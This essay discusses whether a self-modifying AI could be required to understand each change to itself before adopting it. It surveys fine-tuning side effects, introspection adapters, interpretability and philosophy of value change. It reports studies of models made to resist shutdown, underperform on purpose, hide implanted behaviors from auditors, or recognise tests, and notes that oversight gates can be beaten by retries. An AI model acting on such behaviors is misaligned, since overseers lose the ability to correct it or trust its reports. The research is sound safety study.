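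*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) uses predictions to improve changes instead of refusing them. Its system forecasts the result of a proposed change on each task, may revise the change, and learns from its mistakes after testing. It outperformed hyperagents in all four areas tested, with average performance up to 46 percent higher. Such forecasts could make a strict gate less of a hindrance, because the agent would be more likely to pass it.

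The prediction gate would catch a change if the agent misunderstood how it behaves in ordinary cases. It would probably miss a fault that appears once in a hundred cases, because 20 random tests have an 82 percent chance of containing no example. It would also have accepted the program that remembered permissions, since every prediction could have been correct until the rules changed. The gate measures only whether the agent can predict what its successor will do, so it would pass an agent that correctly predicted that its successor would remove the markers or do nothing at all. To prevent this, the gate would also have to reject changes whose predicted behavior is unacceptable.

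### Readable changes with effects that are hard to predict

The comprehension rule is easier to apply to human-readable code than to weights. A person or an agent can compare two versions of the code line by line and read the condition that makes the new editing tool return an error. A change to weights consists of numbers, with no readable description of what they do.

But much of a coding agent's behavior comes from the language model that its code calls. The code of the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run raised the score from 19.0 to 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 23.0 to 33.0 percent with o3-mini. Nobody could have learned the size of either gain from the code alone.

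The rule is easiest to apply to ordinary tools, such as the file editor, because their effects follow mostly from their code. Prompts are just as readable, but their effects depend on weights that the agent may not understand. For example, the hyperagent that became too lenient had edited instructions that anyone could read. Code can also become harder to understand as it grows, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's internal logic too complex for people to interpret.

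## Fine-tuned language models and the contrast with interpretability

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, selected dataset. For example, a company might fine-tune a general-purpose language model on a few thousand customer-support conversations. Fine-tuning is the most common way to change a model that already works. Unlike an edit to a coding agent's tools, it changes the model's weights.

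Someone who has to approve a fine-tuning run can examine the training data and the resulting change in the weights. The data only hints at how the model will behave afterwards. The change in the weights determines the new behavior, but it doesn't exist until training is finished. If the developer trains a copy and keeps the original in service, the reviewer can still examine the change before the successor takes over, but this requires comparing two networks that nobody can read directly.

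### Reading a finished network or restricting how it changes

With interpretability, a network can change in any way, and an outsider examines the result. The name-searching program would install its neural network because the network passed the tests, and an engineer would later study how it predicts positions. Under the comprehension rule, the program would have to follow how the network works before installing it.

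| | Interpretability | Comprehension rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to understand | People or tools outside the system | The current version of the system |
| When | After training | Before the successor takes over |
| What they have to understand | A whole mind, or the parts of it that matter | The difference between two versions |
| What happens if they fail | The network may run anyway | The change does not happen |
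| What it costs in capability | Nothing, unless the findings lead someone to hold a model back | Every improvement that the current version cannot follow |

Understanding a change to a model requires some knowledge of the parts it affects. For example, changing one number in a tax program could be trivial or disastrous, depending on how the program uses it. A change that looks small in the training data can also have large effects on behavior. These difficulties arise even though the rule seems to set an easier task than interpretability does, because a fine-tuned model does most things as the original did.

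### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with code that has security holes. The user never asks for the holes, and the assistant doesn't mention them. The resulting models behaved badly in areas unrelated to programming.

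The researchers also built a dataset in which the user asks for insecure code for an educational purpose, such as teaching a security class. According to *emergent misalignment and emergent alignment*, this eliminated the effect. The article suggests that the unexplained security holes evoke the idea of malice, and that training then strengthens whatever the model uses to produce malicious behavior.

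"The model will learn to write insecure code" accurately describes both changes, but only one makes the model broadly misaligned. Understanding the description of a change is therefore not enough for a gate to predict its consequences. That would require knowing what the current version infers from the examples.

The size of the effect also depends on the model and the measure. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on insecure code, and its rate of unsafe responses to attack prompts rose from 40.75 to 45.4 percent. But fine-tuning on secure code raised the rate more, to 47.85 percent, so the increase on this measure is not specific to insecure code.

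Later examples involve data that looks harmless. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed the researcher Owain Evans for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in mid-2026, describes a dataset of facts such as a person's favorite soup and composer. A model trained on these facts inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him. Qureshi notes that the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

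Researchers constructed these cases on purpose, but the same thing can happen by accident. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that turned out to increase dishonesty after deployment. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) notes that even training a model to have beneficial values can have unanticipated side effects.

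The effects of a dataset can also depend on earlier training that left no visible trace. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes an experiment in which some models first received a round of training that left two behaviors at or near zero. These models and others without that training were then fine-tuned on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that displayed one of the two behaviors. That behavior increased in both groups, but the other increased only in the models that had received the earlier training. Two versions of a model can therefore look the same in tests and respond differently to the same data.

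### How well people and models foresee side effects

Ye and colleagues automated the search for such datasets. Their system found 6,575 sets of about 150 questions and answers that read like ordinary training data but made a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. One set uses everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

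The team then showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviors each would cause. A guess counted as correct if the data caused that behavior at all. Since most datasets caused several, random guessing would have been right half the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63 percent of 168 trials, while GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86 percent.

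Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's success came from often answering "resisting shutdown", a behavior that 67 percent of the datasets caused. Anyone who always gave that answer would have scored slightly higher than the researchers. If only the behavior the search had aimed for counts as correct, the researchers scored 21 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

These numbers probably understate how predictable ordinary fine-tuning is, because the search favored data whose effects were hard to predict. But they overstate how well a real gate would do, because the participants chose from a list of eight possible side effects, and a real gate would have to generate the possibilities itself. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to do this, with four guesses per dataset, it missed the target on 19 percent of the datasets.

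GPT-5.6 Sol was also predicting changes to a model far smaller than itself, with 1.7 billion weights. The result is good evidence that a capable overseer can foresee some side effects, but weak evidence that a model can foresee changes to itself. Ye and colleagues found that larger models were not always better at the task, so a system's forecasts may not improve as it grows.

Some of the datasets did not produce the same side effect when the team retrained on them. A forecast based on the data alone cannot be right about both runs, so a reliable gate would also have to include a check of the model that training produced.

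### Forecasts from the current model's activations

A forecaster can examine the data and also the current model's internals, such as its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a three-neuron network whose activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] on text about cats. These averages define a direction, and a researcher can check how closely other activations align with it.

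Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions of this kind for character traits. If the answers in a training set are further along the dishonesty direction than the model's own answers, training on them will probably make the model more dishonest. Ye and colleagues list persona vectors among the interpretability methods that can screen data before training.

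Wang and colleagues tested a related method that doesn't require choosing a trait in advance:

1. Run the current model on the training examples and record its activations at the end of each one.
2. Average these activations over all the examples to get h.
3. Ask the model a test question, such as what its favorite animal is, and replace its activations a with a + αh while it answers. The number α sets how strongly the data influences the answer.
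4. Use the share of answers that name a particular animal, person or place as the forecast.

They tried this on four datasets designed to make Qwen3-14B favor something the data doesn't seem to be about. GPT-4o read the same data and detected none of these biases.

| Favorite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
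| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction, but its size was wrong enough to badly mislead a gate. The forecast for New York had the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also made the model stop choosing New York, so this change seems to come from the training process, which an average of the data cannot represent.

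Wang and colleagues also report the best result from values of α between 0 and 8, but a gate would have to fix α before the outcome was known, and the forecast is very sensitive to it. With four training examples, the forecast for Reagan fell from 17.6 percent when α was 2 to zero when it was 3, because a push that large makes the model produce nonsense. The main advantage is speed, since the panda forecast took 449 seconds of processor time and the training took 2,519.

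*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that a model holds some information about how it will change. A model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

None of this amounts to the current version understanding the change. An outside procedure extracts the information from the model's activations, and the model never represents the forecast or uses it to make a decision. The forecast is also more like a quick test run than an explanation, because it gives no reason why a dataset would make a model favor pandas.

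### Reports from the changed model

Another approach is to train a copy and ask it what has changed. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way can sometimes describe that behavior. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) describes this ability as unreliable in models that haven't been trained for it.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe changes to its own weights. They made 4,760 small changes to a model's weights, each of which made it bring up a certain topic, such as basketball, but only when a message began with a secret code. They used 4,660 of these changes to train an adapter, a small add-on to the weights that makes a changed model name its topic when asked. On the other 100, a judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for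 accuracy. Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead, it failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models. They suggest that finding the code may be inherently harder, because the model would have to work backwards from a mechanism that only recognizes it. A gate that relied on this method could show that the successor may talk about basketball, but not what triggers it. If the behavior were more dangerous, the trigger could be the most important thing to know.

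The adapters were also specialized. An adapter trained on hidden topics averaged 1.25 at summarizing news a model had learned, while one trained for that task averaged 4.22.

Shenoy and colleagues used larger models and a much wider range of implanted behaviors. They tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have concerning behaviors and not to confess them. An AI investigator allowed ten guesses identified the behavior 59 percent of the time with the adapter, 53 percent with the next-best tool, and 44 percent with the best tool that examines a model's internals.

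The adapter was worse at finding the reason behind a set of behaviors. One model had learned 52 ways to exploit the biases of an automated judge. Its descriptions of its own behavior included 16 of them with the adapter and only 2 without it, but never included the aim of scoring well with the judge. Someone reading these descriptions would learn many of the changes but not the goal that connects them.

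Models with the adapters also report behaviors they don't have. When Shenoy and colleagues tested for deliberate underperformance, 33 percent of responses from two models that did underperform on purpose mentioned it, but so did 15.8 percent of responses from models that didn't. If one changed model in a hundred underperformed on purpose, only about one in fifty responses mentioning it would be correct. An auditor would have to compare many responses from each model instead of trusting any single one.

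All of these researchers implanted a chosen behavior before asking about it. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, instead studied unplanned side effects of fine-tuning. They collected 213 fine-tuned models published online and measured whether each had become safer or riskier than the original in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware. They then trained adapters to report these shifts.

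On new models and new categories, the best adapter gave the right direction (safer, riskier or unchanged) 56.3 percent of the time for models based on Qwen3-14B and 51.9 percent for models based on Gemma3-12B. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48.4 and 51.0 percent. Without an adapter, the models scored 22.3 and 31.8 percent, worse than random guessing. Current models' reports are therefore much more accurate for deliberate changes than for accidental ones, although accurate reports of accidental changes would be the most useful to a gate.

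In all this work, the successor reports on the change. Goel and colleagues point out that their adapter has no access to the original model and may interfere with the change it is supposed to describe. The original would have to evaluate the successor's report to satisfy the comprehension rule, which would put the original in much the same position as Q Home's patient listening to the doctor.

The experiments offer some support for focusing on differences. Shenoy and colleagues implanted two behaviors in models after training the adapter, which then reported them 22 and 26 percent of the time. When the behaviors were already in the original model, the rates fell to 8 and 10 percent. A change seems easier to report than a trait the model had from the start. Focusing on differences would not help with a flaw in the agent's first version, which the comprehension rule cannot repair either.

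### The case for an outside reader

Interpretability tools can detect things that a model doesn't report about itself. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a tool from Anthropic that translates activations into plain English. One part writes a description and another tries to reconstruct the activations from it, so the description has to contain information about them. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated more than 5 percent of the time that the model recognized it was being tested. In most of the evaluations, the model itself almost never said so.

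Interpretability also works on models that already exist, and researchers can examine the same model again as their tools improve, but progress has been uneven. Astral Codex Ten describes high hopes in 2023, when researchers began to match concepts to combinations of neurons. By 2024 and 2025, different teams got different maps of the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might activate on text with no logical connection to religion. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains why his team turned to problems where it can test its methods on today's models.

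Hopes for interpretability rose again in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, which discusses the reactions, thezvi considers the result important but does not think it means interpretability will soon be solved. Even a complete list of what each neuron does would not show how a model will behave, just as a list of a company's job titles does not show what decisions it will make.

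The essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* is more pessimistic. It predicts that a detailed view of today's models would reveal an incredible mess, and that researchers would learn how to make AI more capable before they learned how to aim it. That concern applies at least as strongly to the comprehension rule. A system that learned to understand changes to its own weights would also learn where those weights were inefficient, and the rule would then let it fix the inefficiencies. Better understanding would therefore speed up self-modification as well as make each step safer.

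### Whether the rule needs interpretability anyway

The comprehension rule handles failures of understanding better than interpretability does. If an outsider cannot make sense of a finished network, the developer has already paid for it and has every reason to use it anyway. If a system under the rule cannot understand a proposed change, it keeps its current version, which somebody has judged acceptable. The system might also stay easier to interpret than a network that changed freely, because each part would have been added in a form an earlier version could follow, though nobody has shown this for a large model.

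A language model computes with its weights but cannot read them, much as people think without knowing what their neurons are doing. The current version therefore seems to need interpretability to understand changes to its weights. If so, the rule would still leave the problem that interpretability researchers face, and the system would have to solve it before each change.

A defender of the rule could reply that a model starts with information about itself that an outsider lacks. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding one fixed set of numbers to a single layer more than doubled how often Qwen3-14B reported its behaviors correctly. An addition that small cannot contain much knowledge about any particular model, which suggests that the model already had the information and the addition only helped it report that information.

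Yoshida and colleagues' results weaken this reply. They trained simple classifiers on the same models' internal activations, which did about as well as the adapters at judging whether a model had become safer or riskier. For familiar models and new categories, the classifiers did better on average. An outsider with access to the activations may therefore learn as much about the model from them as from its descriptions of itself.

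A designer could avoid the difficulty by forbidding changes to the weights and allowing only changes to readable code, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. But that would rule out the method that produces most improvements in language models. Allowing fine-tuning only when the current version can predict all the important side effects might be almost as restrictive, because even harmless-looking data can have effects that experts fail to foresee.

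### Combining the two

An outsider could also try to understand a network while it changes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want to monitor training and record each new structure as it enters the weights. They would use these records to estimate how often the finished model would do something catastrophic, without waiting for it to happen in a test, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

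The plan responds to a possible limit on interpreting trained networks. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one with a realistic amount of computing power could learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could hide an algorithm this well, examining them after training would not reveal it, but someone who had watched the algorithm form might still know what it was.

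ARC's plan and the comprehension rule both follow a mind one change at a time. But in ARC's plan an outsider does the understanding, and the current version does not have to understand a step before it is taken. The plan is also far from ready. ARC admits in the post that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

A simpler combination would use existing tools. Suppose a company wants to fine-tune its model on customer-support conversations. The current version reads the data and predicts that its successor will give shorter answers and refuse the same requests. The company trains a copy, which describes its own changes with the help of an adapter, while outside tools compare its activations with the original's. The gate rejects the copy if the description or the comparison reveals an important difference that the current version did not predict, such as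 a greater willingness to mislead customers. This approach doesn't require the current version to read weights or the outside tools to explain the whole network.

Such a gate would raise many false alarms, because adapters often report behaviors that aren't there. Like the prediction gate for coding agents, it could also be beaten by repeated attempts. If every copy had the same hidden flaw and each independent check detected it 59 percent of the time, as the investigator did on AuditBench, the chance of at least one copy getting through in three attempts would be about 80 percent. After a rejection, the company would have to find the cause and change the data before trying again.

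## Minds that learn concepts their earlier versions lacked

A model can predict that its successor will "give shorter answers" because it already knows what that means, but it can't predict a change in this way if training gives the successor a concept the current version lacks. Whether the current version could still understand such a change depends on what counts as understanding, which is hard to define even for people.

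Q Home, who also goes by LemonUniverse, explores this with a thought experiment about a person who knows no calculus:

1. Someone gives the person a black box that solves calculus problems. The person can now get answers but doesn't understand calculus.
2. Someone wires the box into the person's brain, so that the person can use it just by thinking. Q Home says that the person still doesn't understand calculus, because the rest of the mind can't see into the box.
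3. The person reads the box's code and understands each instruction. Even now the person may not understand calculus, because they can know every detail and have no model of the whole.

Q Home compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. One reply to Searle is that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese, and the person and the box together might likewise understand calculus. But this wouldn't help a gate, because the part of the mind that decides whether to keep the box would still know nothing about calculus.

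Suppose an object has traveled t³ meters after t seconds, and the box reports that the object's speed at 2 seconds is 12 meters per second. A person who knows only arithmetic can test this answer. Between 2 and 2.01 seconds the object travels about 0.1206 meters, an average of 12.06 meters per second, and over shorter intervals the average gets closer to 12. Someone who sees why this test works has begun to understand calculus, even if they have never read the box's code.

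Q Home suggests three conditions for a set of facts to amount to understanding. The facts must concern a simple or natural problem or topic. Some of the facts must be general enough to yield many others. The person must be able to notice which general facts they are missing and work out how valuable those facts would be. The averaging method seems to satisfy all three, since it concerns speed, works for many formulas, and is slow enough to make a person wish for a general rule. Q Home doubts the conditions are sufficient, because someone could invent a meaningless set of facts that met them.

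### Four tests of understanding

Like the prediction gate for coding agents, a gate could test whether the current version can predict what a new part will do. But a person with the box in their brain could perfectly predict the answers of an identical box by consulting their own. The gate would have to require that the prediction come from the rest of the mind, and it would then reject some things that people understand well. For example, Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, though they knew how it chose them.

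A rough prediction can leave out details, or it can hold only in a limited range of situations. In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, TsviBT defines comprehending something as knowing it well enough that some conclusions about it will hold across a very wide range of future situations. Most people's knowledge of plumbers holds across a much narrower range. A customer may know that a plumber can fix a valve and can't soundproof a room, without knowing how plumbers fix valves. The customer can rely on this knowledge only until the plumber learns a new trade.

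A gate could instead require an explanation of why the behavior follows. Q Home compares two rules of thumb in chess: a player ahead in pieces will often win, and such a player will often get further ahead. The second helps explain the first, because a small lead that keeps growing will eventually decide the game. It also provides milestones for judging a particular game, since an observer can check whether the lead is growing.

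An explanation like this can be right about most games and miss an important exception. A chess program that relied on it might accept a change that made it capture pieces whenever it could, and then lose to opponents who sacrificed pieces to trap its king. The test would also exclude skills nobody can explain. People walk without knowing how they do it, so under the test, someone who had lost the ability to walk could not approve regaining it.

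A rough explanation with gaps is still useful if the mind can tell which gap caused a failure. Q Home illustrates this with a game in which the player makes a frog jump toward a blue spot. In one level the physics suddenly changes, so the player's usual jumps go too far or not far enough. A player who thinks only about reaching the spot learns little from missing it, but one who tries to get closer with every jump can see which jump went wrong and relearn that part.

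Another possible test is whether the current version could rebuild the new part. Someone who copied the box's code line by line would pass without understanding calculus. A company could also retrain a neural network on the same data without knowing how it works. As TsviBT points out, knowing how to grow something doesn't mean knowing how it thinks. The gate could require the mind to rediscover the part instead of copying it, but most people who understand calculus could never have invented it. How roughly the mind understands the part would then depend on how much help it needs to rediscover it. A student who can reconstruct a proof from a one-line hint understands it better than one who needs half the proof.

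The last test is whether the current version can translate the new concepts into its old ones. The person who reads the box's code can translate each piece of it into additions and comparisons and still not understand calculus. A stricter gate would require a translation of each concept as a whole. For example, "speed at an instant" would become the value that the average speed approaches as the interval shrinks.

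Some concepts are useful because of what they bring together. Mathematicians once studied the rotations of shapes and the rearrangements of an equation's solutions as separate subjects. Group theory showed that both follow the same rules, and it had consequences that were hard to see from the earlier subjects. A translation into the old terms would have left out much of what made the new theory valuable. If an agent's current version has only a rough translation of a new concept, it may have no way to judge how much is missing.

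Of these tests, explanation in separate steps seems the most useful for a gate, because even an incomplete explanation can show where it went wrong. The steps must still use concepts that the current version has or can learn before it decides.

### Why new understanding may bring new values

TsviBT uses the word "novelty" for understanding that is new to a mind and doesn't readily translate into anything already there. In *Structure, creativity, and novelty* (tsvibt, 2022), TsviBT argues that people want artificial general intelligence in order to understand things they don't yet understand. TsviBT acknowledges that this might be false, for instance if solving one huge search problem, such as designing a particular protein, were enough to secure humanity's future. A commenter thought that people mainly want AI to do familiar work faster and more cheaply. If so, the comprehension rule would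 be much less limiting, because many ways of speeding up familiar work need no new concepts.

Some additions to a mind, such as a new word, fit in easily. Others, such as a habit of investigating the boundaries of every problem, affect many existing parts at once. They can change how a part works without anyone editing it, just as code behaves differently when a function it calls changes. For example, an agent with the same goal can act very differently after adopting a new theory of how to make decisions. A gate that examined only the new part would miss these effects.

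TsviBT also argues that a new part gains some control over the rest of the mind if the other parts use its answers without being able to check them. For example, an engineer might design bridges with the calculus box in their brain. If the box's errors always favored steel over concrete, the engineer would build steel bridges without having decided to use steel. The engineer could check some answers with arithmetic, but this takes time and might not remove all of the box's control. If several designs are equally safe, the box could determine which one the engineer considers, even if all its calculations are correct.

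This argument shows that a part can influence a mind in ways the mind can't check, but the part need not have goals of its own. TsviBT offers further reasons to expect that new understanding will affect a mind's values:

- A mind may look for new understanding by running an open-ended search. A program that can keep finding new understanding almost without limit is probably a mind with goals of its own.
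- Understanding gained for one purpose can serve another. Scientists who studied radioactivity out of curiosity, or in the hope of abundant energy, made nuclear weapons possible.
- A mind states its values in the concepts it has. When those concepts change, the old values may not determine how to restate them.

The third reason is the biggest problem for the comprehension rule, because it applies even if the new idea is true and has no hidden purpose. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* mentions people who care about what happens to ghosts. An AI that learns there are no ghosts has no obvious way to respect that concern.

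TsviBT tentatively concludes that a mind gaining a lot of new understanding faces either value drift or conflict. Its values change if it fully integrates the understanding, but if it keeps the understanding separate, it has to live with a second agent whose aims may differ from its own. TsviBT also suspects that integrating new understanding is desirable and that human values must somehow be compatible with it.

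A mind may not be able to avoid both outcomes by refusing the new concept, because a suppressed concept tends to come back in another form, as TsviBT argued against Q Home's chain of models. *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* describes an imagined person with a brain injury who says they can't see a coffee cup but reaches straight for its handle. Asking this person what they can see would not reveal that they can still reach for the cup accurately.

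If a gate refused the calculus box, the mind would still need to know how fast things move. It might build up tables of speeds, shortcuts for common formulas and special rules for falling objects. Each addition could pass the gate separately, and together they could do most of what calculus does, but no version of the mind would have reviewed that combined ability. A strict gate could therefore leave the mind understanding its own abilities less well than if it had accepted the concept openly.

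### Choosing an experience that cannot be judged in advance

People also have to make choices that will change what they understand and value. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Paul, a philosopher at Yale, imagines that Dracula offers you a single chance to become a vampire. The vampires you have talked to all recommend it. A friend who has already accepted tells you that you will be very happy, but that you have to become a vampire to understand why.

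Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes a person in two ways. It teaches them what something is like, which they could not have learned from a description, just as nobody can describe light blue to someone who has never seen color. It also changes something central about what they care about or who they are. Having a first child, joining the military and moving to a very different country can all be transformative.

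People are supposed to make important choices by considering what each option could lead to, estimating how good and how likely each outcome is, and comparing them. Paul argues that this method can fail for someone deciding whether to have a child:

1. The person wants to base the decision on what life as a parent would be like for them.
2. They can't know this until they become a parent.
3. So they can't assign a value to the outcome that matters most to them.
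4. Becoming a parent may also change their preferences, so they don't know who they would be when they lived with the result.

Friends can only describe what parenthood was like for them. A vampire's advice is even less reliable, because the bite may have distorted what the vampire wants. But the argument applies only to people who base their decision on what the experience would be like. Someone who wants a child for another reason, such as continuing a family, doesn't face this difficulty.

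*Expecting the Unexpected* replies that new experiences resemble familiar ones, which often gives people enough partial knowledge to estimate how desirable the new ones would be. For example, a person who has looked after a young nephew knows something about being a parent. Partial knowledge of this kind is a natural way to interpret "roughly" in the comprehension rule, but it helps less the further a change goes beyond anything familiar.

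Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree with Paul that the person lacks more than ordinary information. The person doesn't know which outcomes are possible, let alone which will happen. Steele and Stefánsson still think that a rational choice is possible. The person can add a catch-all to their list for outcomes they can't describe, and value it as they expect a more aware version of themselves would. In the simplest case,

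value now = Σ P(vᵢ) × vᵢ(outcome),

where each vᵢ is one way in which the more aware self might value the outcome, and P(vᵢ) is its probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 percent chance that their more aware self would value parenthood at 10, and a 30 percent chance that it would be −5. Parenthood is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 to them now, so they should choose it over a childless life that they value at 4.

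The person should defer in this way only to a self whose awareness has grown and who has not become worse in any other way. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that this principle may rarely apply. It doesn't settle the vampire case, because a vampire who loves blood may have discovered something valuable or may have been corrupted by the bite.

### Reasoning toward a value that one only partly grasps

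Paul's examples involve a single decision, but the philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people often acquire values through a long process of learning. According to *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, philosophers have usually treated deliberation as working out what follows from the attitudes a person already has. Callard tries to explain how people can reason their way to a value that does not follow from those attitudes.

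*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) begins with a paradox adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson, which implies that a person cannot create a new self. If a person's new value follows from their old ones, they are only working out the implications of who they already were. If it doesn't, the change is not their own doing.

Callard traces the paradox to two requirements. The standards for the earlier and later selves must depend on one another, yet the later self must have a value that doesn't depend on the earlier self's values. These requirements conflict only if the earlier self has to set the standards. Callard argues that the later self sets them, and the earlier self tries to live up to a person it doesn't yet fully understand. This doesn't require the future to cause the past. A music student's present desires cause them to practice, but whether those desires are on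 the right track depends on what there is to appreciate in music.

In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard described a student who listens to classical music partly to get a good grade. The student is embarrassed that grades matter so much and wants to become someone who listens for the music's own sake. The grade motivates the student now, but the student is also aiming at the value of the music, which they can't yet fully appreciate. Callard calls a reason with these two sides "proleptic" and the process of coming to value the music "aspiration". Someone who wants to make a million dollars and knows exactly what they will get out of it has ambition instead.

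Callard's student can't leave the judgment of music to a teacher the way a sick person can leave the medicine to a doctor. The sick person already knows they want to be cured, but the student can't even be sure they want to appreciate music until they have learned to. The student relies on the teacher less and less as they learn.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of the book, finds this theory more baffling than enlightening. It objects that Callard's learners respect their pursuits intellectually but have no actual desire for them. A real student may enjoy some of the music from the start, which would be an ordinary reason to listen to more. Callard would say that this enjoyment doesn't explain everything, because the student's dissatisfaction with listening for a grade is an attempt to acquire a desire, not just another desire.

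Callard also holds that nobody can aspire to a bad value, because aspiration is a kind of learning and people can't learn what isn't true. But a person who only partly grasps a value may not know whether it is good. Someone drawn to the vampires' way of life could find mentors and practice until it felt natural, just as the music student does, and be mistaken throughout about whether that life is good.

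### Ways out of the dilemma

The comprehension rule forbids all novelty and most serious learning if understanding a change means translating it fully into old concepts. But if any accurate description is enough, the rule forbids very little, and the calculus box would pass as "a part that answers questions about speed".

Conitzer illustrates both problems with stories about humans who serve ants. In one story, the humans may take only actions that the ants can recognize. When a fungus spreads, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another story, the humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies in order to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this and can't understand it even afterwards.

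Unlike the ants in these stories, which can't learn, a mind under the comprehension rule can study a concept before adopting it. The person in the thought experiment could learn to estimate speeds with arithmetic before anyone connected the box. But studying a concept already changes the mind, so the rule would have to cover learning too, and many small lessons might add up to a large change.

In a comment on *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, Q Home suggests protecting human values without specifying them exactly, by drawing a box around them and telling an AI not to disturb the contents, even if it doesn't know exactly which of them count as values. In a story by Conitzer about this kind of protection, humans may do anything except alter an anthill, and they fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to defending it. The ants might have liked to settle other planets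 in slightly different anthills, but the humans can't offer them this.

Deferring to a more aware self would be more flexible, but a mind that hasn't yet changed would have to guess what that self would want. In another of Conitzer's stories, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do, including whether they would like to travel close to the speed of light. There may be no answer, because ants that understood the question would no longer be the same kind of creature. An approval check that relied on the successor's own opinion would have a different problem, since a corrupted successor might also approve of itself.

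TsviBT would prefer a mind's values to already refer to things it doesn't fully understand, so that they can survive a change in its concepts. Callard's music student has a value of this kind. Nobody has shown how to build one into an AI, and it would be hard to test. People can check whether an AI knows where the cheese is in a maze by looking for themselves, but they can't do this for ideas that are alien to them. Davidmanheim similarly argued, in reply to Q Home, that judging the cases people can reach doesn't tell them about the cases they can't, and that simple extrapolation gets less reliable the further it goes.

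A more modest approach is to let a mind use new understanding within limits before integrating it. For example, the mind could accept only answers it can check. A new part might factor 8,051 into 83 × 97 by a method the rest of the mind can't follow, but the rest can confirm the answer by multiplying. *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* notes that an observer can ignore how a search works if it has a single, verifiable answer and a perfect implementation. The answer must be the only right one so that the new part has no choice that could influence the rest of the mind.

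TsviBT also raises the possibility that a mind could follow a new part's advice only when the consequences have an unambiguous meaning in the mind's old concepts. Under this limit, Conitzer's humans could use the antifungal, because "fewer ants will die" makes sense to an ant even if the treatment doesn't. But the ants would have to trust the forecast, which might leave out effects they have no concepts for.

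A gate with both limits would allow much useful work. The engineer could use the calculus box to calculate speeds and loads, and check the answers with arithmetic, long before understanding calculus. But the engineer would have to ignore the box's advice on which of several safe bridges to build.

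## Small understood changes that add up to a large one

A student can understand each lesson of a calculus course when it comes, even though the last lesson would have made no sense on the first day. Similarly, the comprehension rule lets a system end up far from where it began, as long as each version can understand the next step. But the original version approves only the first step, and it may not understand where the later ones lead.

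### Why understanding does not pass along a chain

Suppose the name-searching program, which starts by reading from the top of the list, changes its routine four times:

1. It adopts binary search on a sorted list.
2. Instead of always looking in the middle, it guesses a position from the name's spelling, as people do with a dictionary.
3. It turns each name into a number, fits a straight line to the positions of the names, and reads its guesses off the line.
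4. It replaces the line with thousands of short segments, which fit the list more closely.

Each version has the concepts it needs to understand the next change. The original could not have understood the fourth change, because it lacks the concept of treating a name as a number. Many small neural networks also compute a chain of line segments, so the final routine may make the same guesses as the network that the original program rejected.

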